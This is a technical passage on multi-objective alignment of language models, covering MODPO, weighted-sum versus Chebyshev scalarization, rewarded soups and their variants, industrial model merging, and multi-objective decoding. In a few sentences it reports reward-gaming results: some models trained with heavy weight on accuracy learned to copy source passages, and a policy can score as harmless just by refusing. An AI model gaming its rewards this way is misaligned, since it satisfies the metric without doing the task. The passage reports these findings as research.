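A simpler method runs DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together and weights the two losses. This leads to a different policy because it averages the annotators' percentages instead of the rewards. In the example, 88% of annotators prefer the harmful answer for helpfulness and about 2% prefer it for harmlessness, which averages to 45%. The odds of the harmful answer then fall only to 67% of their reference value. A percentage cannot go below zero, so a very strong safety objection counts for little more than a moderately strong one. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO consistently did better than loss weighting. They suggest that learning from two noisy sets of comparisons at once makes training harder, and the averaging of percentages may be another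 reason.

In practice, MODPO works like this:

1. Choose an objective *k* that has comparison data. Train reward models for the other objectives, or reuse existing ones.
2. Choose *w*, with $w_k$ above zero, and start from a copy of the reference model.
3. For each comparison, compute the margin from the other rewards and update the policy with the loss above. The policy does not have to generate any responses.
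4. Return to step 2 for the next *w*, keeping the same reward models.

In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the helpfulness comparisons for step 3 and computed the margin from a harmlessness reward. To get this reward, they first trained a model for harmlessness with DPO, then took its log-probability ratio to the reference model. The loss divides by $w_k$, so it cannot be used when helpfulness has zero weight. For that end of the front, they used the harmlessness model.

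MODPO can work without real comparisons. If a random process picks the "preferred" response, the labels carry no information about quality, and only the margin guides the training. Coherence grades and word counts can therefore enter as margins, without anyone comparing pairs of answers for coherence or length.

The safety results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, at six weightings from harmlessness alone to helpfulness alone. In a controlled version, they used two existing reward models both to label the training data and to score the results. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO generally scored higher on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly higher on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can become harmless simply by refusing, which is easy to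 learn through reinforcement learning.

A second version used the original human labels. GPT-4 judged the harmlessness of the answers and GPT-3.5 judged their helpfulness, because judging helpful answers to harmful requests went against GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better Pareto front, but no humans judged the answers. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF.

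A separate test on long answers to factual questions comes closer to measuring coherence, because one of its rewards penalized irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages. Giving this reward more weight made answers less redundant without much loss in overall preference, and MODPO did better than MORLHF. But some models trained with a lot of weight on factual accuracy or completeness learned to copy passages from the source text.

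### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

Papers that propose newer methods often raise a more basic objection to weighted sums. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, make the same objection for agents that must balance accuracy against the number of tools they call, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies it to safety.

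On a plot of all attainable pairs of scores, with one objective on each axis, points with the same weighted total for a given *w* lie on a straight line. Maximizing the total means moving this line outward until it last touches the set of attainable points. If the front has a dent, the line stops at the bumps on either side and never reaches the points inside. Changing *w* tilts the line, but it still misses those points. Points where the line can stop for some *w* are called supported.

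For instance, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, scored for safety and helpfulness: a refusal (1, 0), a full answer (0, 1) and a muddled partial answer (0.4, 0.4). Neither the refusal nor the full answer dominates the partial answer. But the partial answer's weighted total is always 0.4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the partial answer.

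This holds if the model must give one fixed response. But a language model samples its responses, so it can refuse half the time and answer in full the other half. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats the partial answer on both objectives. The partial answer is therefore not on the front of all stochastic policies, and the weighted sum does not miss an optimal policy by leaving it out.

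The same reasoning works in general. The expected score on an objective is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

which is linear in the probabilities. If π and π′ are two policies, then $\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi'$ is also a policy, and its scores lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of attainable scores is therefore convex: it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so its front has no dents. For every point on such a front there is a *w* whose line touches it. Nor does generating text token by token get in the way, since any distribution over complete responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

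*Panacea* (2024) also proves that weighted sums recover the entire front when the set of attainable scores is convex. For a related class of decision problems, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Mixtures of those policies give the other points.

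Because of the flat sides, the weights don't always determine which policy training will find. In the example with three responses, equal weights give the refusal, the full answer and every mixture of the two the same total of 0.5, while any other weights favour either the refusal or the full answer. A KL penalty removes the ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows for finite problems that if every objective includes the same KL penalty, each *w* has a single best policy, and sweeping *w* reaches every point on the front.

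That front counts closeness to the reference model as an objective, so its policies may not be Pareto optimal on the raw scores. In the earlier example, with *w* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), moving the harmful answer's 14% probability to the safe partial answer would improve safety and brevity and leave coherence unchanged. The formula gives a different policy only because this change would move the policy too far from the reference model.

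A language model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear and non-convex way, which Lu and colleagues give as a further reason to expect dents. But such a dependence does not by itself put a dent in the set of scores. A softmax, for example, is a non-linear function that turns three parameters into three probabilities. With suitable parameters, it can get as close as one likes to any distribution over three responses, so the front it can approach has no dents.

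The objection holds when the available policies cannot be mixed. Averaging the output probabilities of two networks generally gives a distribution that no single network of the same kind can reproduce exactly, especially if training changes only a small LoRA adapter. Lee and colleagues therefore call closure under mixing an idealization for any single parameterization. Developers can still obtain the mixture by keeping both models and sending each prompt to one of them at random. If another method's model scores below the straight line between the scores of two weighted-sum models, random routing between those two does better on average.

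With deterministic decoding, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it also cannot flip a coin between refusing and answering a single prompt. This matters much less over many prompts, because the model can refuse some and answer others. With a thousand prompts like the one above, refusing 500 and answering 500 gives the same average of (0.5, 0.5).

Mixing may not be a solution when the goal is not an average. Someone who wants every answer to be reasonably safe and helpful gains nothing from a model that refuses half the time and complies fully with harmful requests the other half. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes the related objection that a weighted sum lets gains in helpfulness or user satisfaction offset violations of safety, privacy or the law. This objection is just as strong when the front is convex, and for safety it is the more serious of the two objections.

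An alternative is weighted Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a target instead of maximizing a sum. With a target of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for both the refusal and the full answer, and 0.6 for the partial answer. If only these three responses are available, this method selects the partial answer, which no weighted sum can select. If mixing is allowed, it selects the even mixture, which has a shortfall of 0.5, and this also breaks the tie. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares the two approaches for multi-objective reinforcement learning and recommends Chebyshev.

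An improvement over fixed weights does not show that the front was concave. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their methods multiplies the weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. In another, with equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. The factor leaves the relative weights of the objectives unchanged, so training still maximizes the same weighted sum. A change in how fast the model learns explains the gains better than an ability to reach concave parts of the front.

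### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps along the front

Evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced results, even when the weighted sum can reach every point on the front. In the three-response example, with the brevity weight at zero, raising the safety weight from 0 to 0.1 increases average safety by 0.056, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.018.

Jiang and colleagues derived how fast the result moves. For two objectives on a single prompt, again with the KL penalty included in both, the speed along the front is

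$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1-r_2)$$

where *w* is the weight on the first objective. The variance is large when the policy divides its probability between responses that favour different objectives, such as a risky but helpful answer and a safe refusal. A small change in the weights then shifts a lot of probability. Once the policy has settled on one response, the same change does almost nothing. A lower β concentrates the movement in a narrower range of weights.

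Their method, SURF, corrects the spacing. It starts with evenly spaced weights, briefly trains a model at each and measures the distances between neighbouring results. From these distances it estimates how far along the front each result lies, then chooses new weights that should make the distances equal. It continues training the existing models with the new weights and repeats the cycle.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model that summarized Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9 with the same amount of training per model, although the ratio varied a lot between evaluation batches of 64 prompts. The hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03.

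In another experiment, the results were out of order as well as unevenly spaced. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on HelpSteer answers. They split the training data into better-rated and worse-rated answers, and the algorithm learned how much to use each part. Each of HelpSteer's five scales had its own objective, which was the model's loss on answers rated at least 3 out of 4 on that scale. In each run, one objective had a weight of 0.96 and the other four had weights of 0.01 each.

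Two existing algorithms, run with fixed-weight sums, explored the Pareto front in a "highly irregular" way. Putting nearly all the weight on one objective did not reliably make the model relatively strong on it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the non-convexity of language model training. Their own algorithm, which uses weighted Chebyshev scalarization, responded to the weights in a more orderly way.

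The experiment shows that fixed weights can be an unreliable control, but it does not show that the front was concave. The loss on an answer is a convex function of the model's probabilities, so over unrestricted policies a weighted sum would reach the whole front here too. The policies in this experiment were heavily restricted, because the model had to fit a mixture of two training sets. The objectives also overlapped, since an answer rated highly on several scales counted towards each of the corresponding objectives. The comparison changed both the training algorithm and the way of combining the objectives, so either change could have produced the more orderly results.

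## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models (rewarded soups)

A rewarded soup needs only one training run per objective, instead of one for each setting of the objective weights. A developer could train one model for safety, one for coherence and one for brevity, then average their parameters in whatever proportions they choose. The result is a single network the same size as each of the originals, so it takes no more compute to run.

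It is not obvious that this should work, because averaging two good networks often produces a useless one.

### The recipe and its two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start from one shared model and train a separate copy of it on each reward, $R_1$ to $R_N$. This gives *N* sets of parameters, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$.
2. Pick mixing coefficients $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_N$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and compute the average $\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$.
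3. Repeat step 2 for many choices of λ. Score each average on validation prompts with the reward that the user cares about, and keep the best one.
4. Use that network like any other.

Only the first step involves training. When a user wants a different balance, the developer repeats steps 2 and 3, which require only generating and scoring responses. If the user's reward is a known weighted sum, the objective weights *w* are an obvious first guess for λ. Adding an objective takes one more training run and leaves the existing models unchanged.

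The method rests on two working hypotheses. Under the first, the average does at least as well on every reward *k* as the interpolated scores of the models that went into it:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

For example, if two models score 80 and 40 for safety, the model made by averaging their parameters equally should score at least 60. This is a modest requirement, because sending each prompt to one of the two models at random already gives 60 on average.

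The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the averages together form the Pareto front that the training procedure can reach. If so, for every *w* there is a λ whose average is the best possible model for that weighted sum, and training a separate model for each *w* would give no better result.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The first hypothesis is a version of linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which two models are linearly connected if the loss anywhere on the straight line between them is at most slightly higher than the loss of the worse model. Rame and colleagues' hypothesis is stricter because, for every reward, it compares the averaged model's score with the interpolation of the two models' scores rather than with the worse score.

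A standard bound shows how much an even average can lose. Write $\ell$ for the loss and *K* for a limit on how sharply it curves:

$$\ell\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

If the parameters of two models are close, the loss of the averaged model cannot be much higher than the mean of their losses. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so two models fine-tuned from the same start stay close. The bound holds for any smooth loss, including one that neither model was trained on, so it also limits how much averaging can harm the safety of a model trained for brevity.

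Averaging networks trained from different random starting points can also blend unrelated units. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's behaviour, so two networks can compute the same thing with their units in different orders. When models start from the same parameters, each unit tends to keep its original role.

Shi and colleagues showed that such symmetries matter in practice. They trained one model for relevance and another for factuality, both from T5-large, an older Google language model. In the last two layers of one model, they reversed the signs of two matrices that the network only uses multiplied together. The two minus signs cancel, so the model's answers stayed identical, but averaging its parameters with the other model's now gave a noticeably worse result.

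### What the language-model experiments found

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to follow instructions, then tested soups on it. They used PPO to train a LoRA adapter for each reward. For summaries, one reward model gave more weight to completeness and the other to faithfulness to the source.

They compared the fronts with a version of hypervolume that measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so here a lower figure is better:

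| Summarization task | Rewarded soup, two runs | MORLHF, one run per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

MORLHF did somewhat better on news, and the soup was ahead by less than 1% on Reddit posts. On both tasks, the soups lay above the straight line between the two specialists, and the two methods' fronts had similar shapes. Averaging still worked on the news task after twice as much training. The soups' summaries also stayed fluent, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text) between those of the two specialists.

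Rewarded Soups also tests more than two rewards, by training four assistant models, each on a different reward model, and averaging them in equal shares. The averaged model balanced all four rewards. However, all four reward models rated whether an answer was adequate to the question, and they differed mainly in architecture and training. The test shows that four adapters can still work after averaging, but it provides little evidence about goals as different as safety and brevity. The summaries were only 16 to 32 tokens long, so they also left little room for conflicts over length.

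Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups are likely to do worse when the rewards oppose each other. In their image-captioning experiments, soups did best relative to MORLHF when the two rewards were similar, and did worse than MORLHF when one reward was METEOR, which clashed with the other metrics. Results for an image generator also got worse when they added a reward for avoiding unsafe images, because that reward tended to be low for high-quality images. They also note that linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding without a full theoretical guarantee, that their theory covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, and that a soup can inherit the flaws of its reward models.

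Shi and colleagues later tested objectives that come closer to a real conflict. They trained LLaMA-2-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then averaged the parameters of the three models. With equal coefficients, the soup scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46 on these objectives, while the means of the three models' scores were 0.32, 0.31 and 0.60. The first hypothesis therefore failed on two of the three objectives. In each of the ten mixtures they report, at least one score fell below its interpolated value, though sometimes by only about 0.02.

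This soup leaned towards helpfulness more than expected from its coefficients. Randomly sending 40% of prompts to the helpfulness model, 34.5% to the harmlessness model and the rest to the humour model would give average scores of about 0.45, 0.21 and 0.45. The soup does slightly better on all three, but its main advantage over random routing is that it needs only one network.

### A good average that is not the best

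Even when the first hypothesis holds, the second can fail. A toy model with two parameters is enough to show this. Call the parameters *x* and *y* (they no longer stand for a prompt and a response), and let the rewards be

$$R_1 = -(x^2+4y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(4(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\big)$$

| Model | Parameters (*x*, *y*) | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $R_1$ | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Trained on $R_2$ | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
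| Random routing, half each | – | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Even soup | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best model for equal objective weights | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The soup easily beats the interpolated score of −2.5. Both rewards are dome-shaped, so the first hypothesis holds for every λ. But the model at (0.8, 0.2) beats the soup on both rewards. No soup can reach that model, because every average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) has *x* equal to *y*. For every soup on this line except the two endpoints, some other model dominates it.

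This is because the rewards are sensitive to different parameters. $R_2$ is four times as sensitive to *x* as $R_1$ is, and the reverse is true for *y*. A good compromise therefore sets *x* close to its best value for $R_2$ and *y* close to its best value for $R_1$. A soup can't do this, because it moves both parameters by the same fraction of the distance between the two models.

Rame and colleagues analyse this case in general. They assume that each reward is quadratic, which is reasonable when the models stay close together, and that each training run reaches its reward's maximum. Let $\eta_{1j}$ and $\eta_{2j}$ be the curvatures of the two rewards along parameter *j*, and let *w* be the objective weight on the second reward. The ideal share of the second model for that parameter is then

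$$\hat\lambda_j = \frac{w\,\eta_{2j}}{(1-w)\,\eta_{1j}+w\,\eta_{2j}}$$

In the example, with *w* = 0.5, this gives 0.8 for *x* and 0.2 for *y*. The best single coefficient is a weighted average of these ideal shares, here 0.5. The soup loses the weighted sum of their squared distances from that coefficient, $2.5\times0.3^2 + 2.5\times0.3^2 = 0.45$, which is the gap between −1.25 and −0.8.

From this they derive an upper limit on the loss. Let *M* be the largest ratio between the two curvatures along any parameter, and let Δ be what each reward loses when one moves from its own best model to the other's, assuming the same Δ for both. Then

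$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta$$

With equal objective weights, the limit grows with *M* as follows:

| Largest curvature ratio *M* | Most that the best soup can lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8% of Δ |
| 4 | 9% of Δ |
| 10 | 17% of Δ |
| Without limit | approaches 25% of Δ |

The toy example has *M* = 4 and Δ = 5, so the limit is 0.45, and the soup's loss equals that limit. Rewards that depend on different aspects of an answer will tend to have a larger *M*, which fits the observation that soups do worse when rewards differ more.

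Giving each parameter its own coefficient would remove the loss in this setting. But that requires estimating the curvatures, which is hard for a network with billions of parameters.

The analysis also shows that setting λ to *w* can be wrong even when some soup is optimal. Suppose each reward curves equally in all directions, but the second curves three times as sharply as the first. The best soup for equal objective weights is then one quarter the first model and three quarters the second.

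### The optimum need not be an average

Shi and colleagues proved in 2024 that the second hypothesis can also fail for policies trained with a KL penalty. Their counterexample has only three possible responses, which the reference model gives with equal probability. Each of three rewards gives 1 point to one response and 0 to the others, and β is 1.

The network has two layers. Each specialist sends its signal through its own unit with strength 1 in both layers. This raises the logit (the score that the network turns into a probability) of its favoured response by 1 × 1 = 1. Averaging multiplies the connection by $\lambda_i$ in each layer, so the logit becomes $\lambda_i \times \lambda_i = \lambda_i^2$.

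Now take objective weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3). In the optimal policy, the logits must differ by steps of one third, as in $(t,\, t+\tfrac13,\, t+\tfrac23)$. A soup could match them only if

$$\sqrt{t}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac13}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac23} = 1$$

because these square roots would be its mixing coefficients. But the left side is already about 1.39 at *t* = 0, and it grows with *t*. No soup gives the optimal policy.

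The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how large they are in practice. In this example the failure is small. The optimal policy assigns the three responses probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%, and the soup with λ = *w* assigns them 27%, 30% and 42%. On the reward minus the KL penalty, the reference model scores 0.333, the soup 0.365 and the optimum 0.370, so the soup obtains most of the possible gain.

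The same double shrinking can affect LoRA adapters, because each adapter adds a product of two matrices, *BA*, to the model's weights. If a developer combines two specialists equally by averaging their *B* matrices and *A* matrices separately, each specialist's own product is scaled by a quarter instead of a half, and the result includes cross-products that neither specialist was trained with. Averaging the *BA* products directly avoids this.

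Shi and colleagues also warn that the relationship between *w* and the best λ can be complicated, so setting λ = *w* may give poor results. Choosing λ on validation data, as in the original recipe, avoids that mistake but cannot produce a policy outside the set of averages. To reach such a policy, a developer has to change the models being averaged or combine them in another way, for instance by mixing their predictions.

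### Training on mixed rewards before averaging

In an ordinary soup, each specialist trains as if the other objectives did not exist. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, instead train every model on a mixture of all the rewards, with a different one dominant each time. (They describe Personalized Soups, a 2023 method by Jang and colleagues, as another ordinary soup, with one model per reward and the user's objective weights as the mixing coefficients.) Their method, Bone Soup, has five steps:

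1. Choose a dominant share *b* between 0.5 and 1. With *n* objectives, each model's reward puts *b* on one objective and divides the rest equally among the others.
2. Try *b* = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training for a fifth of the usual number of steps. Keep the value whose soups have the largest hypervolume.
3. Train the *n* models in full on their mixed rewards.
4. For a requested *w*, find the combination of these mixtures that adds up to *w*. If the columns of a matrix *B* hold the mixtures, the mixing coefficients are $\lambda = B^{-1}w$.
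5. Average the models with these coefficients. Then move the result somewhat further away from the model before reinforcement learning, by an amount chosen on validation data.

In the toy example, with *b* = 0.8, the two models end up at about (0.5, 0.06) and (0.94, 0.5). Their even average, (0.72, 0.28), scores −0.83 on both rewards, compared with −1.25 for the ordinary soup and a best possible score of −0.8. Averaging does less harm here because both models lie on the true front and are closer to the desired compromise.

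Results are worse at the ends of the front, however. With *b* = 0.8, a user who wants only the first objective gets λ = (4/3, −1/3), which extrapolates beyond the models instead of averaging them. In the toy example, this gives about (0.35, −0.09), which scores −0.16 on $R_1$, compared with 0 for the ordinary specialist. Extrapolation can also break a model. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary soups stopped giving meaningful answers at coefficients of (3, −2) or more extreme. Bone Soup's models lie closer together, so the same coefficients would move the parameters less.

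Xie and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B for assistant answers and Reddit summaries, and on the smaller T5-large for long answers to questions. The table gives the hypervolume, and this time higher is better. The ranges cover three versions of Bone Soup.

| Objectives | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
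| Faithfulness and preference (summaries) | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.19–0.21 |

Bone Soup did better on every pair, although a method that writes the objective weights into the prompt reached 1.23 on the summaries. The extra push in step 5 may account for part of the gain, and a developer could apply it to an ordinary soup too. The choice of coefficients also mattered. Using *w* directly as λ with the same mixed-reward models gave worse results than an ordinary soup for the pair of factuality and completeness, and only slightly better results for the other two pairs of question-answering objectives.

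On the T5 tasks, Bone Soup also had a larger hypervolume than MORLHF. That comparison is weak because a front with few points covers less area, and MORLHF's fronts had only two or three points, while Bone Soup's had nine or more. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the scoring.

This recipe is less simple than the original method. Testing three values of *b*, each for a fifth of a full training run, increases the total amount of training by up to 60%. Adding an objective changes every mixture, so all the models need retraining.

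### Filtering out the conflicting examples

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, change the training data instead of the rewards. They train with DPO and blame poor soups on preference pairs where the objectives disagree about which response is better. Such pairs pull the specialists' parameters in opposite directions. The method removes them before training:

1. Score both responses in every pair with a reward model for each objective. Put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each reward model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
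2. For each objective *i*, compute the gap $g_i$, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's.
3. Combine the gaps into a consistency score between −1 and 1:

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

4. Keep the pairs whose score is at least a threshold τ, and train one model per objective on what remains of its dataset.
5. Average the models with many different λ, score the averages on a small validation set and discard every average that another one dominates.

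The score is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of ones. With two objectives, gaps of (2, 0.5) give 0.86, gaps of (2, −0.5) give 0.51 and gaps of (1, −1) give 0. A threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the rejected response is not better on either objective.

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF and separated the effect of filtering from that of averaging, with τ = 0.7:

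| Model | Training pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | all | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness specialist | all | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Soup of the two | all | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness specialist | consistent only | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness specialist | consistent only | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Soup of the two (VC-Soup) | consistent only | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Much of the improvement comes from filtering. The helpfulness specialist trained on consistent pairs beats the ordinary soup on both objectives without any averaging. Averaging adds a further gain, because VC-Soup scores higher than that specialist on both objectives and well above the midpoint between the two filtered specialists. The parameters are also consistent with the explanation, since the filtered specialists lie closer together and their changes from the starting model point in more similar directions.

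With honesty as a third objective, VC-Soup scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty, compared with 1.28, −1.38 and 0.68 for an ordinary soup. DPO on all three objectives at once, with weighted losses, scored higher on harmlessness, at 0.46. In separate two-objective tests judged by GPT-4, VC-Soup's answers beat those of every other method.

The weakness of filtering is that it discards the examples that show what to do when objectives conflict. If a refusal is safer but less helpful than the alternative, filtering may remove the pair from both datasets. After filtering, the highest harmlessness score in the table fell from 1.12 to 0.71. Xu and colleagues also found that the front became shorter as they raised τ, just as removing conflicting pairs narrowed the range in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. Filtering helps a user who wants a moderate balance,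 but one who wants as much safety as possible may be better off with the specialist trained on unfiltered data.

### Merging in companies' own models

Companies also average models trained for different purposes, though mainly to produce one good compromise rather than a range for users to choose from. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes two rounds of averaging. Cohere first averages experts trained by supervised fine-tuning on different capabilities. It then trains a second set of experts on preference data, starting from the averaged model, and averages those too.

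This lets separate teams work on separate capabilities, each with its own data and settings. Cohere sets the mixing coefficients by manual search, giving more weight to an expert when the merged model is weak in that expert's domain. That usually improves performance in the domain, but the drop in performance elsewhere is much harder to predict. More complex merging methods brought no significant improvement over plain averaging.

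Cohere's experience supports the view that merged models should share a starting point and be trained in compatible ways. All its experts start from the same instruction-following model. To find experts that damage the others' abilities, the company builds merges that leave out one expert at a time. It found that even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' data could cause this damage. It therefore adds some data from other domains to each expert's training, an idea similar to Bone Soup's mixed rewards, and concludes that consistency between experts matters more than maximizing each one's performance.

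Averaging the parameters takes little computing time, but testing each candidate merge against a wide range of measures takes a lot. Cohere tracked about 500 separate measures of performance, and evaluation became the bottleneck. Choosing λ on validation data therefore takes more computing time for a large company than for a research team with two reward models.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that a company runs on its own servers, and is another industrial case where merging followed a failed attempt at joint training. The developers first tried reinforcement learning on several domains at once, but the model learned to satisfy the other rewards while following strict instructions less reliably. They then trained three experts from one shared model, one each for following instructions, calling functions and handling general requests. They merged the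 first two and then added the third, using spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of parameters instead of a straight line.

After merging, Cohere adds a polishing phase to repair flaws that merging introduced and to align the whole model with human preferences. This phase starts with supervised fine-tuning on the best data, then alternates between training on fixed preference data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cohere does this after merging because human preferences, unlike a skill such as coding, affect everything the model does.

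## Combining the models' predictions during generation

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from one trained model per objective, as a rewarded soup does. A rewarded soup mixes the models' parameters, which affect the answers only indirectly, whereas MOD keeps the models separate, runs all of them for every token and mixes their predictions. Because MOD uses only the models' outputs, the sign reversals that spoiled parameter averaging in the T5 test do not affect it.

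### The rule for the next token

A language model computes a logit, the score behind each probability, for every token in its vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. MOD works like this:

1. Train one model per objective, all from the same reference model and with the same KL penalty.
2. Run every model on the prompt and the response so far to get its logits.
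3. Multiply each model's logits by its objective weight, and add up the results for each token.
4. Append the token with the highest total, then return to step 2.

Adding weighted logits amounts to multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective weight:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{MOD}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

A low probability from one model therefore greatly lowers the combined probability. With equal weights, a token that gets 64% from one model and 1% from another gets a combined value of $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.01}$, or 8%, before rescaling. A plain average would give it 32.5%.

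New objective weights take effect at the next token, without any training. The models can differ in size as long as they share a tokenizer, but the developer has to keep all of them in memory.

### Why the product is optimal for whole responses

Suppose each model is optimal for its own reward under the same penalty, so that $\pi_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)/Z_i$. Multiplying the models' probabilities for a whole response *y* gives

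$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\; \exp\!\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big) \prod_i Z_i(x)^{-w_i}$$

The objective weights sum to 1, so the reference model appears once. The last product is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves $\pi_w$, the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards.

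The earlier example with three possible responses confirms this. With equal weights, the product for response A is $(0.0484 \times 0.581 \times 0.112)^{1/3} = 0.147$. The products for B and C are 0.291 and 0.292. Dividing each by their sum gives the fourth row:

| Policy | A: full harmful answer | B: curt refusal | C: safe partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for safety | 5% | 47% | 48% |
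| Trained for coherence | 58% | 7% | 35% |
| Trained for brevity | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| Product of the three | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on equal weights | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain average of the three | 25% | 43% | 33% |

The plain average gives the harmful answer more often because the coherence model gives it a high probability, and low probabilities from the other two models can't rule it out. Averaging whole-response probabilities is the same as sending each prompt to one of the three models at random. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the expected accuracy of such an average cannot exceed that of its best member. A product can exceed this limit because it can concentrate on answers to which all the models give high probability.

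The result depends on the KL penalty. Without one, a model trained on a single reward would always give the response with the highest reward, and its probabilities would contain no information about the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards that are highest for opposite responses, and two compromises, one that scores well on both rewards and one that is worthless. The two specialist models give each compromise zero probability, so no method of combining their predictions can identify the good one.

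The penalties also need to have the same strength. If one model had half the β of the others, its reward would have twice the intended weight in the exponent.

### Where the exactness is lost

The proof is about whole responses, while MOD chooses one token at a time. The exact probability of the next token contains an additional factor:

$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; F(y_{\le t}) \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}, \qquad F(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{\text{rest}} \prod_i \pi_i(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})^{w_i}$$

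*F* measures how closely the models' predictions for the rest of the response match. It is 1 if they match exactly and smaller otherwise. MOD leaves out *F* because computing it would require summing over every possible continuation.

Suppose a safety model and a helpfulness model each assign 50% probability to each of two possible openings. After the first opening, the safety model refuses 98% of the time and the helpfulness model answers in full 98% of the time. After the second, both models continue in the same way. The token rule gives the two openings equal probability. But *F* is $2\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.28$ for the first opening and 1 for the second, so the exact policy would choose the first 22% of the time.

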